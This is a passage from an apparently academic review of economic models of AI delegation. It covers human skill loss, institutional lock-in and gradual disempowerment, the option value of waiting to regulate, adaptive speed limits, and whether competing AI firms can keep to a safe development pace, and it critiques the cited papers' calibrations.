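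Their objection is strongest where somebody owns the better alternative. A company selling decision-support software benefits from keeping people in charge of decisions, and it could price its product to encourage that. Nobody owns human judgement, so no seller would accept early losses to preserve it, while sellers of AI agents can accept such losses to win customers. Puffert adds that the efficiency argument leaves out who wins and who loses. An outcome could be efficient for banks and borrowers taken together and still leave loan officers unable to regain their former role.

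David named three conditions for this kind of persistence: parts that must fit each other, gains from using what others use, and investments that are hard to undo, including people's skills. Railway gauge shows how these combine. George Stephenson took the gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches from coal tramways near Newcastle, and it now covers more than half of the world's routes, although most engineers have preferred a broader one. No rail or wheel from the early nineteenth century remains in use, but the gauge has lasted because railways replace track and wheels at different times, and each new part has to fit the old ones. Banks could face the same difficulty if their records, software and staff all assumed that a model made the loan decisions, because replacing any one of them alone would not restore human decision-making.

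### Skills that fade with disuse

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, show how a lock-in point can arise from skill alone. Their model follows one learner who faces many similar tasks, does some of them and hands the rest to AI. It tracks the learner's skill, θ, and the share of tasks delegated, *d*, both between 0 and 1:

rate of change of θ = θ × (1 − θ) × [(1 − *d*) × (1 − θ) − δ × *d* × θ]

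rate of change of *d* = κ × *d* × (1 − *d*) × [(1 − θ)² − (1 − θ_AI)²]

In the first equation, practice raises skill in proportion to how much the learner still has to learn, and delegation lowers it at a rate set by δ. In the second, θ_AI is the AI's skill, and the squared terms measure how badly the learner and the AI perform. The learner delegates more when the AI performs better than they do and less when it performs worse, at a speed set by κ.

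If the delegated share *d* is fixed from outside, as in the exogenous models, skill settles at (1 − *d*) / (1 − *d* + δ × *d*) from any starting level above zero. With δ = 2, a learner who delegates 10% of tasks ends up at 0.82, and one who delegates half at 0.33. Lowering the share again restores the skill, so there is no lock-in.

When the learner chooses how much to delegate, two stable outcomes appear. In one, the learner delegates nothing and has full skill. In the other, the learner delegates everything and has no skill. A boundary runs between them, and learners who start slightly to either side of it drift apart. The boundary passes through a balance point, called a saddle, which lies at θ = θ_AI and

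*d* = (1 − θ_AI) / (1 − (1 − δ) × θ_AI)

With the default values, θ_AI = 0.5 and δ = 2, the saddle is at a skill of 0.5 and a delegated share of one third. The 33% figure applies only to learners at that skill level. Less skilled learners cross the boundary at a lower share, so beginners are the most exposed.

Better AI lowers the boundary at every level of skill, so a learner can end up on the wrong side of it without changing any habit. At an AI skill of 0.8, the saddle is at a delegated share of 11%. If something similar held for whole organisations, the lock-in point would fall while delegation rose, and both changes would shorten the response window.

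The harm from delegating also takes longer to show when the AI is better. A learner who is less skilled than the AI gets better results at first by delegating, but later falls behind an identical learner without AI. Huang and Vishnoi prove that this reversal always comes, and no later than when the learner without AI would have caught up with the AI. For a learner who starts with a skill of 0.4, catching up takes about 0.7 time units if the AI's skill is 0.5, and about 11 if it is 0.9. Until the reversal, anyone judging by results would see an improvement. This delay corresponds to the visibility lag for institutions, which can be roughly fifteen times longer with the better AI.

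The lock-in in this model depends on leaving the choice to the learner. A school or employer could bring back someone who had crossed the boundary by banning delegation, because practice always rebuilds skill that has not reached zero. Rebuilding skill to 0.5 takes about 3.1 time units from 0.1 and about 5.6 from 0.01, so waiting makes recovery slower. The learner also has to regain enough skill to avoid crossing back after the ban ends.

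Lost skill may be harder for a profession to recover than for a single learner, since a profession loses its last teachers as well as its practice. But a profession can also keep a few experts while everyone else delegates. The model covers neither possibility, and Huang and Vishnoi present it as a qualitative account that they have not fitted to human behaviour. They do find the same two outcomes in several variants. For example, if learners also gain some skill by studying the AI's answers, the low-skill outcome remains, but with skill above zero.

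Their definition of loss assumes that a person who keeps practising eventually performs perfectly, while the AI stays at θ_AI, so heavy delegation must end in worse results. This assumption matters more for advanced AI. If the AI is better than any person could become, this kind of loss disappears. People can still lose the ability to check the AI or take the decisions back, but the performance measure leaves that out.

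### Institutions that lose the capacity to decide

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) applies a similar idea to governments after the arrival of AGI, meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive work. Sahoo, a fellow of an AI safety mentoring programme in Cambridge, argues that AI systems push governments towards visible crises when they select information for how much attention it attracts. In this account, prevention then loses money and staff, and officials hand more decisions to AI because deliberation looks slow. Each time this happens, fewer people are left who could contest the AI's recommendations.

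The model measures human capacity to decide, *C*, year by year:

*C* next year = *C* × (1 − δ × *D* − α if the capacity goes unused)

Sahoo sets δ at 0.08 and α at 0.09. *D* is the share of decisions made without human deliberation, so the 8% yearly erosion applies in full only when *D* is 1. Disuse takes another 9%. Once capacity falls below some threshold, rebuilding it would cost more than institutions are willing to spend. Sahoo estimates that capacity will reach that threshold in 15–20 years, or in 25–35 years with measures such as public registers for contesting AI decisions, although a chart in the same paper gives 25 ± 4 years.

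The paper does not give a numerical value for the threshold, and the date depends heavily on that value. The table shows how long capacity takes to fall from 100% to different levels.

| Threshold | Years at 17% a year (full delegation and disuse) | Years at 8% a year (full delegation only) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of original capacity | 3.7 | 8.3 |
| 25% | 7.4 | 16.6 |
| 10% | 12.4 | 27.6 |
| 5% | 16.1 | 35.9 |

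At the higher rate, 15–20 years corresponds to a threshold of 6% to 2% of capacity remaining. A government might well become unable to recover long before it had lost 94% of its capacity, in which case the dates would be far too late.

Sahoo varies both rates and gets results from 8 to 50 years. The equation guarantees a threshold in every case, although the paper treats finding one each time as a sign of robustness. No term in the equation raises capacity, so capacity must eventually fall below any positive level as long as some delegation or disuse continues. A model in which governments could hire and train people might also have a threshold, but that would have to be shown.

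The calibration is also weak. Sahoo cites experiments in which people's ability to correct an AI's mistakes fell by 10–15% a month, and infers a yearly rate of 10–15%, but a monthly loss of that size compounds to 72–86% a year. The evidence for α includes a claimed 10–20% monthly loss of cognitive skill, cited to a paper titled *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*. The title suggests a different subject and, if anything, the opposite finding. The remaining support comes from studies of outsourcing and privatisation, which are more relevant but concern work delegated to people rather than to AI.

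As a historical check, Sahoo also reports that American federal spending on prevention, by the paper's classification, fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024 and did not recover after the financial crisis. The paper describes this as a fall from 86% to 52% of total federal spending, but total spending runs to trillions, so the percentages make sense only as shares of prevention and emergency spending combined. More importantly, most of the decline came before governments had delegated much to AI, so it may show that crises crowd out prevention, but not that delegation does.

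That timing suggests a different reply to Sahoo, that institutions may already have been losing capacity and turned to AI partly for that reason. If capacity falls 17% a year, a government that starts with half its former capacity reaches any given threshold 3.7 years sooner. The remedy would also change, because restricting delegation would not restore skills that officials had lost before it began. To decide between these accounts, researchers would need to measure the same institutions' capacity before and after they delegated.

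### When adoption weakens the response itself

The institution in Itkin's model responds slowly, but its strength stays the same however much the population defies it. If delegation erodes people's leverage, as Kulveit and colleagues argue, a model should let delegation affect the institutional response in two opposing ways. More delegation gives more people reason to object, but leaves them less able to turn their objections into enforcement.

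Some of the weakening can happen without any loss of democratic power. Once a policy is in place, people invest in ways that depend on it and so have more to lose if it ends, which political economists call policy persistence. Suppose a permissive rule lets a bank delegate its lending, which saves the bank £2 million a year but does £3 million a year of harm to borrowers. A neutral legislator would end the permission. But suppose the bank has already closed its lending department, and rebuilding it would cost £15 million, or £1.5 million a year over ten years. Ending the permission would now cost the bank £3.5 million a year, so the same legislator would leave the rule alone. The bank would also be willing to spend up to £3.5 million a year on lobbying to keep the rule, instead of £2 million. A bank that expected a ban might even delegate faster to make the ban too expensive.

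This example doesn't require corruption or ignorance, and it works even if the visibility lag is zero. The harm stays the same, but the cost of stopping it rises until it exceeds the harm. If the law had required the bank to keep its lending department, the original comparison would still hold, though the bank would save less by delegating.

Reform can also stall when everyone agrees it is necessary but nobody wants to pay for it. Economists model this as a war of attrition, in which the side that gives way first bears the larger share of the cost. Suppose restoring human review of lending costs £10 billion, and banks and taxpayers each hope the other will pay. The side that concedes pays £8 billion and the other pays £2 billion, so outlasting the other side saves £6 billion. Waiting costs each side £1 billion a year. In the symmetric equilibrium, each side is as well off conceding as waiting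 a little longer, and the average wait is the £6 billion saving divided by the combined waiting cost of £2 billion a year, or three years.

If AI profits or public payments to displaced workers halved the cost of delay for both sides, the average wait would double to six years. If banks lost nothing by waiting, they would have no reason to concede, and reform would come only when taxpayers accepted the larger bill. Delegation could therefore slow the institutional response even if the public knew the full extent of the harm.

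The toy brake, *k* × *d*, can illustrate the combined result of these effects. Suppose the reaction weakens in proportion to delegation, so that the brake becomes *k* × *d* × (1 − *d*). With the original reaction strength of 5, the brake never exceeds 1.25, which is less than the advantage of 2, so delegation climbs to 100% instead of stopping at 40%.

With a stronger reaction (*k* = 10), delegation that starts low settles at 28%, and delegation that starts between 28% and 72% falls back to 28%. Above 72%, the weakened response can no longer stop delegation from rising to 100%. This lock-in point follows from the assumption that delegation reduces the force of the response, and was not set by hand.

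This model can also change abruptly as AI improves. If the advantage rises from 2 to 2.4, the stable level rises from 28% to 40% and the lock-in point falls from 72% to 60%. At 2.5 the two meet at 50%, and above that no stable level remains. Officials watching the delegated share would see it rise from 28% to about 50% as the advantage grew by a quarter, but they could not tell from those figures that the next small improvement would remove the stable level.

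Lags make matters worse. Suppose people take a year and a half to recognise a harm that begins at 10% delegation, and legislators need another two and a half years to act. If the odds of delegation double every year, delegation has reached 64% when the law takes effect. If the law's force is proportional to the share not yet delegated, it has only 36% of its full strength. If the odds double every two years, delegation has reached only 31% and the law keeps 69% of its force. A simulation of this kind can produce a calendar date for the end of the response window, but the date will move by years depending on the assumed growth rate.

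How the response weakens as delegation grows matters as much. If people keep most of their leverage until delegation is well advanced, so that the force of the response falls as 1 − *d*³, even the weaker reaction of *k* = 5 is enough to hold delegation at about 44%, and the lock-in point lies near 79%. The two versions of the brake differ only in how quickly people lose influence. When firms have delegated half of their decisions, people keep half of their influence in the first version and seven-eighths in the second.

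## Models of the best time to act

The institutions in the models so far have little choice about when they act. Economists have also asked when a well-meaning government should act if it can choose the time. Waiting lets it learn whether a technology does harm, but meanwhile some harm, or some dependence on the technology, may become permanent.

### What waiting is worth

Suppose a regulator must decide whether to let a group of banks delegate their lending to AI over two periods of several years each. Delegation saves £10 million per period but has a 40% chance of being harmful, in which case it also does £20 million of damage per period. The expected gain is £10 million minus 40% of £20 million, or £2 million per period. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the regulator should therefore allow it at once, for an expected total gain of £4 million.

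Now suppose that by the end of the first period, research will show whether delegation is safe, even if no bank delegates, and that a bank which has delegated cannot go back. If the regulator waits, society gains nothing in the first period. In the second, the regulator allows delegation only if the research has found it safe. There is a 60% chance of that, and safe delegation is worth £10 million, so society gains £6 million on average, £2 million more than if the regulator had allowed delegation immediately. If banks could go back, the regulator should allow delegation immediately, because society would gain an average of £2 million in the first period and still gain an average of £6 million in the second.

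Arrow and Fisher (1974) made this argument about wilderness in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. Developers can build on preserved land later, but nobody can restore the wilderness once they have built. If people will learn more about what the land is worth, preserving it has an additional value, which economists call *option value* (or quasi-option value, to distinguish it from a related idea about aversion to risk). In the bank example, a regulator who ignored the coming research would value waiting at £2 million, the expected gain from allowing delegation one period late. The research raises this to £6 million, so the option value is £4 million. The regulator isn't averse to risk and compares only averages.

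### Rules can be irreversible too

Option value can favour caution about regulation as well as about technology. In *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (1998), the economist Robert Pindyck pointed out that environmental policy involves two irreversibilities that work in opposite directions. In his example, a rule that makes power stations install filters imposes a sunk cost, which nobody can recover if the filters turn out to be unnecessary. This is a reason to wait. Pollution that lasts for decades is a reason to act early, because no later rule could repair the damage.

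In *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, Pindyck (2001) gives the example of an industry that emits 300,000 tons of a pollutant a year. Each ton does $20 of damage for every year it remains in the environment, and 2% of the stock disappears annually. Ending the emissions would cost $2 billion, which could not be recovered. At a discount rate of 4%, the avoided damage is worth $2.5 billion, so a rule ending the emissions appears to be worth $0.5 billion.

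But in ten years the government will learn whether the damage is $10 or $30 a ton, which are equally likely. At $10 the avoided damage is worth $1.25 billion, less than the rule costs. At $30 it is worth $3.75 billion, a net gain of $1.75 billion. A government that waits therefore has a 50% chance of gaining $1.75 billion in ten years, and that chance is worth about $587 million today. That is $87 million more than the rule is worth if adopted immediately.

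Small changes to the example reverse the answer.

| Change to the example | Better choice | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| None | Wait | $87 million |
| The pollutant disappears at 1% a year | Act now | $162 million |
| Repeal would recover 90% of the rule's cost | Act now | $98 million |
| Damage will turn out to be $0 or $40 a ton | Wait | $506 million |

The last row may be surprising, because the argument for waiting is stronger even though the worst case is worse. If damage turns out to be high, the government ends up with the rule whether or not it waited. It gains from waiting only if damage turns out to be low, because it has then avoided paying for the rule. Pindyck calls this a "good news principle".

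In Pindyck's model, the damage per ton fluctuates forever and the government can act at any time. The government should wait until the benefits of a rule are γ/(γ − 1) times its cost. If damage has no upward or downward trend, γ = ½ + √(¼ + 2*r*/σ²), where *r* is the discount rate and σ is the size of the yearly fluctuations. With a discount rate of 4% and fluctuations of 20%, the benefits must be twice the cost. With fluctuations of 40%, they must be about 3.7 times the cost.

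All of this assumes that a late rule would reduce emissions as well as an early one, which is doubtful for AI delegation. Suppose that after ten years the industry might have passed a lock-in point, beyond which the rule no longer works. If that were certain, waiting would mean never acting, and acting now would be better by the full $0.5 billion. With Pindyck's original numbers, waiting is better only if the chance that a late rule still works is above 85%. With the wider range of damage in the last row, that chance needs to be above only about 50%. Uncertainty about harm can therefore justify some risk of being too late, but the calculation has to include the size of that risk. *Opposing Irreversibilities in Environmental Policy* (Sims and Finnoff, 2014) reaches the related conclusion that two thresholds, one environmental and one economic, guide policy when both kinds of irreversibility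 are present.

### Why a faster technology might call for slower adoption

Pindyck's government chooses between acting and waiting. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) instead models how quickly each sector of an economy should adopt a technology such as generative AI. Each sector starts with an old technology and can switch to the new one. Output grows faster with the new technology, but there is some chance that it will cause a disaster, such as mass disinformation or AI-aided cyberattacks. The damage is proportional to how productive the technology has become. When disaster strikes, each sector using the new technology may be unable to switch back.

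Nobody knows at first whether a disaster will happen. If one is coming, it arrives at a constant average rate, so every year without one makes people more confident that none will come. A sector should switch to the new technology when

*N* − *O* > μ × λ × η × [*O*/(*r* − *g*) + (*D* − 1) × *N*/(*r* − *G*)]

Here *N* and *O* are the sector's output with the new and old technologies, *G* and *g* are their growth rates, and *r* is the discount rate. The left side is what the sector gains this year by switching. On the right, μ is the current probability that a disaster will ever come, λ is the yearly rate at which it arrives if it is coming, and η is the probability of being unable to switch back. Their product is the chance per year of getting stuck. The square brackets contain the cost of getting stuck, which is the old technology's lost output plus the amount by which damage (*D* times output)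 exceeds output.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, the chance of a disaster starts at 20%. This is twice the median estimate of existential risk in a 2022 survey of AI researchers because the model includes lesser harms. A disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average, half the sectors get stuck with the new technology, and damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The old technology grows at 2% a year and the discount rate is 4%. Acemoglu and Lensman report that full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8%.

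| Year | Sectors that should have adopted, growth of 2.6% | Growth of 3.8% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | under 1% |
| 20 | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 100% | 100% |

Adoption starts slowly and accelerates, because confidence has to build before the more dangerous sectors can switch. The faster technology should start spreading sooner but take longer to reach every sector.

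A better technology can be worth adopting later because faster growth increases the potential loss more than the benefit of switching a year earlier. After 30 years, switching gains a sector about 3.6 times as much per year with the faster technology. But for a sector stuck with a harmful technology, the present value of the damage in excess of output is about ten times as large, because the damage grows from a higher level and keeps growing faster. Faster growth also puts more of the technology's total value in the distant future, so a few years' delay gives up a smaller share of it.

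The result holds only if damage exceeds the benefits and grows in proportion to productivity. If a disaster did a fixed amount of damage, faster growth would favor adopting sooner, because even a stuck sector's output would eventually exceed the damage.

The headline result also depends heavily on the discount rate. With growth of 3.8% and a discount rate of 4%, losses decades away count almost as much as losses today. At a discount rate of 6%, the same formula gives full adoption after about 24 years for the faster technology and 31 for the slower one, so the order reverses.

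The results depend heavily on the assumption about switching back. If every sector could return to the old technology after a disaster, all of them should adopt the new one as soon as it became more productive. At the lower growth rate, cutting the chance of getting stuck from one-half to one-tenth shortens the path to full adoption from about 43 years to 22. Acemoglu and Lensman choose one-half for illustration and say very little is known about the right values for any of these quantities.

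Unregulated firms adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. In one example, a firm bears the square root of the damage multiple, so it treats a damage multiple of 5 as about 2.2. Firms would then all have adopted after about 31 years instead of 43. A tax on using the technology, charged before any disaster has happened, could correct this. With a separate rate for each sector, the rate in the most dangerous one would start at about 99% of output and fall to 26% after thirty years without a disaster. A single rate for all sectors, adjusted over time, would also work in this example, because firms bear the most damage in the sectors that do the most damage to society and so already adopt in the right order.

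A single tax rate cannot change the order in which firms adopt AI, so it fails when that order is wrong. For example, a social media company might profit from AI that floods its platform with disinformation, and would then be among the first to adopt when it should be among the last. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that a government can do better with a regulatory sandbox, which lets safer sectors choose freely but bars the most dangerous ones from adopting until a set date.

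### When only use reveals the harm

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, evidence about a disaster arrives at the same rate no matter how many sectors have adopted the technology. Joshua Gans calls this lab learning. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), he asks what changes under learning by doing, where evidence comes only from use. In his two-period model, the chance of detecting a real harm in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted the technology.

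The bank example shows how much depends on this. The table compares letting every bank delegate now with waiting one period.

| Source of evidence | Can banks go back? | Allow now | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Yes | £8 million | £6 million |
| Research | No | £4 million | £6 million |
| Use | Yes | £8 million | £2 million |
| Use | No | £4 million | £2 million |

Waiting is better only if research can detect the harm and banks cannot reverse delegation. Even then, the regulator should allow delegation now if the research has less than a 50% chance of detecting a real harm by the end of the first period.

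In Gans's model, when only use reveals harm and banks can't reverse delegation, it is usually best to let some of them delegate. With the figures above, the best first-period share is 75%, which is worth £4.25 million. Without any prospect of learning, the best share would be 100%, so the prospect of learning makes an optimistic regulator more careful.

Learning has the opposite effect on a pessimistic regulator. If the chance of harm is 52%, delegation loses money on average, and a regulator who expected to learn nothing would never allow it. But letting about 46% of the banks delegate is worth £0.7 million, because good news would allow the rest to follow. If banks could go back, a trial of all of them would be worthwhile up to a 67% chance of harm. (The draft prints a formula for this limit that gives 200% here, which cannot be a probability. The figure of 67% follows from the payoffs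 Gans sets out.)

Gans expects laboratory tests to work best where the laboratory resembles the real world, as it does for drugs or building materials, and less well where people change their behaviour in response to AI. A test might show that students cheat more with a chatbot, but not how teaching would adapt over several years. He also recommends funding AI designs that the market neglects, so that firms have something safer to switch to if a regulator discovers a harm. Collingridge similarly advised keeping options open.

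Both kinds of learning probably apply to delegation. Researchers can test whether a credit model refuses reliable borrowers without any bank handing over its lending, but they can only find out whether loan officers lose their judgement after five years of disuse by waiting while some stop practising. A ban on delegation would then lengthen the visibility lag, and so would unrestricted delegation that nobody recorded.

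### A speed limit

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model a regulator and an AI firm that learn both from the passage of time and from the scale at which the firm uses its technology. The firm can never reduce that scale. It knows at least as much as the regulator, and it gains more from success, or suffers less from failure, than society does. The regulator can choose any system of charges and limits but does not know exactly what the firm has learned.

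One recommended policy is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far a firm can expand its use of a technology in each period, revised as evidence arrives. For instance, a regulator might let banks delegate 10% of lending decisions this year and 30% next year if complaints and defaults stay low. Otherwise, the cap would stay at 10%. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology itself, and the firm is free to go more slowly.

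Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy has a better worst case across everything the firm may have learned. If the firm knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, no policy can do better than the regulator's own choice of speed, so no policy can guarantee more than that. If the firm knows more, it will sometimes stay below the cap. The firm is keener to expand than society is, so anything that persuades it to hold back is also a good enough reason for society to want it to. The cap is therefore never worse on average than direct control by the regulator.

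An adaptive speed limit also needs no commitment. Suppose a regulator had promised to keep the cap at 10% for five years. If the technology looked safe after two years, the regulator would want to break the promise, and firms would expect it to. An adaptive limit avoids this problem because the regulator would still choose to follow it at every later date. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, when the technology has a finite number of possible levels, no other policy has both this property and the best worst-case outcome across everything the firm might know or want.

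They also mention another reason for slowing down. Governments need time to write laws and build institutions, and harm may be harder to repair when the technology is in wider use. Their results still hold when they add this to the model. A speed limit then gives governments more time to respond, as well as giving people time to learn.

### The case for waiting with AI law

Writers who oppose early AI legislation apply option value to the law itself. Rinehart (2025) borrows the idea of a real option from finance in *The Value of Waiting*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. A company that can build a factory next year, but doesn't have to, benefits from that flexibility while demand is uncertain. In Rinehart's view, a regulator that passes a rule today gives up the same kind of flexibility. Waiting would not leave AI ungoverned, because the American government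 already has more than 500 relevant regulations, standards and other documents, as well as powers over consumer protection and product recalls.

The argument is stronger if early rules tend to be wrong and are hard to remove. Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, think both are true. They criticise bills in California and New York that applied their strictest duties to AI models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The sponsors meant to cover only the largest models, but as training runs grow, ordinary models cross the threshold. Once a law is in force, companies arrange their business around it, and some come to benefit from keeping it. Laws also spread. A Californian rule on the flammability of furniture became in effect a national standard, and people only later understood the health harms of the flame retardants that manufacturers used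 to meet it.

Dickinson, in *Law Proofing the Future* (January 2026), adds that large technology companies are well placed to shape rules that their smaller competitors cannot afford. The social network Bluesky, for example, stopped operating in Mississippi after the state required platforms to verify users' ages. Lawmakers also lack detailed knowledge of how people will use a new technology, and American agencies face so many procedural requirements that they avoid updating rules. Dickinson concludes that legal change in response to technology should be "rare, modest, and general", and that courts should instead apply existing law on negligence, fraud and defective products. Because courts decide actual disputes, the law develops as the facts emerge.

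Dickinson and Frazier accept that legislators may act anyway, and suggest three safeguards. A sunset clause makes a law expire unless legislators renew it. A sunrise clause delays a law's effect until some condition is met, such as an agency having the staff to enforce it. A required review checks whether the law reduced the harm it targeted. Dickinson and Frazier doubt that many legislatures will use these safeguards, because visible action wins more votes than patient revision.

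### Which is harder to undo

Option value favours waiting only if the rule is harder to undo than the consequences of not having it. In Pindyck's example, acting now is better if the government can repeal an unnecessary rule and recover more than about 75% of its cost. Repeal recovers almost nothing if the rule made firms scrap their equipment, but it recovers all of the remaining cost if the rule imposed only yearly expenses, which firms stop paying once it ends.

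A requirement that banks keep some loan officers making decisions is mostly of the second kind. If it were repealed, a bank could close the department within months. Reopening a closed department means finding and training people, which cost one bank £15 million in the earlier example. The requirement is therefore easier to undo than the delegation it prevents.

A legislature would still have to repeal the rule, and Dickinson and Frazier's argument is strongest here. Suppose the full cost of a rule is recoverable but the government might fail to repeal it. With Pindyck's original numbers, acting now is better if the chance of repealing an unnecessary rule is above about 34%, even if a late rule would certainly work. With the wider range of damage, the chance has to be above 75%. Someone who thinks legislatures almost never repeal their mistakes could reasonably prefer to wait in either case,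 if they are also confident that a late rule would work.

These thresholds come from an invented pollution problem and can't be applied directly to AI. They do show that the case for restraint requires both that bad rules last and that late rules still work. Rinehart, Dickinson and Frazier argue mainly for the first claim. The political process they describe also casts doubt on the second, because firms that build their business around the absence of a rule gain a reason to oppose it, like the bank in the earlier example that had closed its lending department.

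Bad rules may also be easier to change than the argument implies. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI before they took effect, when few firms had paid the full cost of complying. A sunset clause would remove much of the problem by making repeal the default, if legislators can be persuaded to include one.

Courts are a weaker substitute for early rules on delegation than for early rules on physical injury. A borrower wrongly refused a loan because of a faulty model might sue the bank, but nobody can sue because a profession has lost its skills. Even for physical injury, the common law did little for the workers in Ogburn's account. Dickinson and Frazier concede that courts can be slow, but think delay is better than locking in mistakes. With delegation, the delay may allow a mistake to lock in.

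The argument for restraint is strongest against detailed rules about how engineers build AI, which are likely to become outdated and be expensive to comply with. It is much weaker against a duty to record which decisions an AI system makes, because recording costs little, the duty is easy to repeal, and the records provide the evidence that advocates of waiting need.

### Regulators who cannot choose their moment

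These models mostly assume that a regulator can act as soon as it decides to. A response lag alone does not necessarily change Pindyck's answer. If every law took five years to come into force, the early rule would be worth $409 million and the late one $480 million, so waiting would still be better. But the late rule would take effect after fifteen years and would be more likely to come after lock-in. In the response-window example where the odds of delegation double every year, only 3.2 years passed between visible harm and lock-in, so a rule that took effect after ten or fifteen years would be too late.

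Preparation can shorten the lag while keeping the option to wait. A legislature can write a law before it knows whether the law is needed and have it take effect only if specified evidence appears. This is a sunrise clause, though used for a different purpose than Dickinson and Frazier intended. Legislators would have to agree in advance on what counts as evidence, which may be easier before any firm depends on the outcome.

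A slow legislature can also make reversible delegation effectively irreversible. In the bank example, allowing delegation now is worth £8 million if banks can go back and the regulator stops them as soon as the harm appears. If stopping them takes another full period, harmful delegation continues until the example ends, and the value falls to £4 million, the same as if the banks could never go back. The advantage of learning by doing therefore depends on the regulator being able to act quickly on what it learns.

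Rinehart's real option likewise has no expiry date, whereas holders of financial options usually lose the right to exercise them if they wait too long. If delegation reduces people's political leverage, as Kulveit and colleagues argue, the option to regulate AI loses value as delegation spreads, and a government may be unable to tell how much value remains.

Acemoglu and Lensman assume away most of the response problem. In their model, everyone recognises a disaster immediately, and firms that can abandon the technology do so voluntarily because their own share of the damage exceeds the benefit. The government therefore has nothing left to do once a disaster begins. A bank whose lending model harms mainly borrowers would have no such reason to stop. Koh and Sanguanmoo likewise assume a perfectly enforced cap. They acknowledge that political action may not happen even when it is warranted,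 and they leave open who should set the cap and how anyone would monitor it.

These models also leave out competition between firms within a market. Acemoglu and Lensman put one representative firm in each sector, Koh and Sanguanmoo study the regulation of a single firm, and Gans considers only what a planner would choose. In these models, a firm that learns its technology is dangerous can therefore hold back without losing customers to a rival, which real banks might not be able to do.

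## Whether competitors can hold back before the law arrives

Competitors can slow down before a law requires it. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called on the industry to slow its most advanced work so that safety research and institutions could catch up, and the heads of several competing companies soon voiced support. If such restraint held, it would give a slow legislature more time to act. The example of the ten banks gives a reason to doubt that it would hold, since each bank does better by delegating, no matter what the others do. But banks compete with the same rivals year after year, and a bank that expects retaliation, or fears a disaster that would ruin every bank, has to weigh that against the customers it would gain this year.

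### A pace that two firms can keep

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two profit-seeking firms would keep to a safe pace without a government. Each firm develops its technology at any speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, which stands for the state of safety research or the preparedness of institutions, advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. Nothing goes wrong while the leading firm stays at or below the threshold. Once the leading firm is above it, a disaster that would end both firms' profits for good could strike, and the chance of this each year is called the hazard. Pacing means advancing at speed *g*, exactly along the threshold.

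A firm that races raises its own profit at a rate α and lowers its rival's at a rate β. In this example, α is 20% a year, β is 10%, the threshold moves at half the racing speed, and firms discount the future at 30% a year. (Fudenberg and Koh use these proportions in one illustration. The figures here treat their unit of time as ten years and keep the hazard constant.) Profits grow by 5% a year if both firms pace and by 10% if both race. A firm that races while its rival paces increases its profit by 15% a year.

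At these growth rates, whether the firms can hold back depends on the hazard. If it is below 5% a year, both firms do better racing together than pacing together, so no amount of monitoring can keep them pacing. If it is 10% or more, a firm that cheats by racing while its rival paces gains 10 points of growth but adds at least as much expected loss from ruin, so pacing can last even if nobody ever discovers the cheating. Between these two cutoffs, which are (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, a firm gains from cheating only until its rival notices.

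The *detection lag*, *L*, is the time a competitor needs to notice that a rival has broken a shared limit. Fudenberg and Koh equate it with the time between developing a system internally and releasing it, because rivals can see only what a firm has released. A firm that secretly races for *L* years advances by *L*, while its rival, still pacing at speed *g*, advances by *gL*. The cheating firm therefore gains a lead of *L*(1 − *g*). Both firms then race at the maximum speed of 1, so the gap never closes.

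Firms can keep each other to the pace by threatening to race forever once they see a breach. Whether the threat is enough depends on what cheating is worth. With a constant hazard λ, the formula for that value simplifies to

*B*(*L*) = (1 − exp(−*qL*)) / *q* + exp(−*qL*) / *p*

where *q* = *r* − α + β*g* + λ, *p* = *r* − α + β + λ, and *r* is the discount rate. The first term covers profits while the rival still paces, and the second covers profits after it has begun to race. Pacing is worth 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)), and it can hold as long as *B*(*L*) is no larger.

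With a hazard of 9% a year, pacing is worth four years of a firm's initial profit. Cheating is worth 3.6 years of profit if the rival notices after one year, 3.8 if it takes three and 4.1 if it takes ten. Pacing is worth more only if the rival notices within 6.1 years, by which time the cheat would have a lead of about three years of racing. The table gives this limit for other hazards.

| Hazard per year | Longest detection lag at which pacing can hold | Cheat's lead at that lag (years of racing) |
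|---|---|---|
| 4% | None | – |
| 6% | 0.9 years | 0.4 |
| 7% | 2.0 years | 1.0 |
| 8% | 3.5 years | 1.7 |
| 9% | 6.1 years | 3.0 |
| 10% or more | Any | – |

The years depend on invented growth rates, but the pattern does not. Restraint is easiest when firms think they face a large risk of losing everything. Firms that think the risk is small will race even if they can watch each other perfectly. It is also an equilibrium for all firms to race at every lag, even when the hazard is above 10%. The hazard depends on whichever firm is ahead, so a firm that slows down while a rival races regardless loses profit without making anyone safer. The table therefore shows when restraint is possible, but firms could still race in those cases.

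### Restraint depends on institutions too

This kind of restraint cannot make up for slow institutions, because the pace that firms can agree on depends on how fast institutions move. At a 9% hazard, the longest tolerable lag is 6.1 years if the threshold advances at half the racing speed, but under ten months if it advances at a quarter. If it advances at less than a tenth of the racing speed, even the shortest lag is too long.

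Holding back is harder after a late start. Suppose both firms are already above the threshold and must pause until it catches up. With the same numbers, they prefer pausing to racing only if the wait is less than about fifteen months. The EU's AI Act took 3.3 years, so firms that expected a similar law to take as long would keep racing.

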